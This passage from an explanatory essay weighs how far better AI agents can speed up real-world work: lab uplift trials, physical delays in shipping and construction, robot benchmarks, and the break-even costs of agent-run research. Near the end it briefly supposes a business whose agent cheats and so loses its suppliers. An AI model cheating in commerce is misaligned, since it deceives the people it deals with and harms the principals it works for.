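So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

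AI seemed to help most with growing cells. People with access to it succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. A model's speed doesn't affect how fast cells grow, so the time saved presumably came from avoiding mistakes.

Reliability matters more than writing speed here. Suppose each attempt at an experiment takes three weeks, including two days of reading and planning, and has a one in three chance of success. The experiment then takes nine weeks on average. A model that does the reading and planning instantly saves less than 10% of that time. Advice that raises the chance of success to two in three cuts the average to four and a half weeks.

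Shipping and construction have similar delays. A machine ordered from abroad has to cross the ocean, and concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength. Better planning can prevent a wrong order or let builders do two jobs at once, but it doesn't shorten the voyage or the time concrete takes to harden. Even the supply of computing power depends on shipping and construction. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras adds capacity in stages until 2028, however many agents OpenAI can run in the meantime.

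More attempts help only if someone pays for more laboratories, machines and staff, and only if the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

Robots could eventually replace some of the staff, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In Butter-Bench, a test in which language models direct a robot through simple household tasks, people succeeded 95% of the time and the best model 40%, according to *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). Later models may do better. Until robots improve, an agent can hire people to do physical work, but at human speed and prices.

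### Which limits better models can remove

These examples could all soon be out of date because success rates are rising quickly. The top score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose more than eightfold in a year, partly because of better test conditions, and agents' success rate on OpenAI's longer research tasks more than doubled in seven months. Within about a year, there was also reason to reconsider the conclusion from the first vending trials that agents could not manage a business for long.

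Small improvements can also have large effects near a break-even point. In the research example, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time costs $180,000 per good paper, more than twice the human price. At 10%, it costs $36,000, about half the human price. A test with no successes could easily miss a change from 2% to 10%, so Kirgis and colleagues' result is reassuring only in the short term.

The argument is strongest where the model's own errors are the main obstacle, as with invented citations and bad purchases. It is weaker where other people respond to what the model does. Intruders face defenders who also get better models, and a business that cheats may lose its suppliers however capable its agent is. In physical work, better models can reduce the number of failed attempts, but each attempt still takes as long as cells need to grow or concrete needs to cure.

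Reliability also takes time to prove when results arrive slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 agent-run shops fails in its first year, an owner would need to see 59 shops run for a year with no failures. The owner could open all 59 at once but would still have to wait a year. By then developers would have released newer models, and the owner would have to choose between the proven model and a newer one that is probably better but has no track record.
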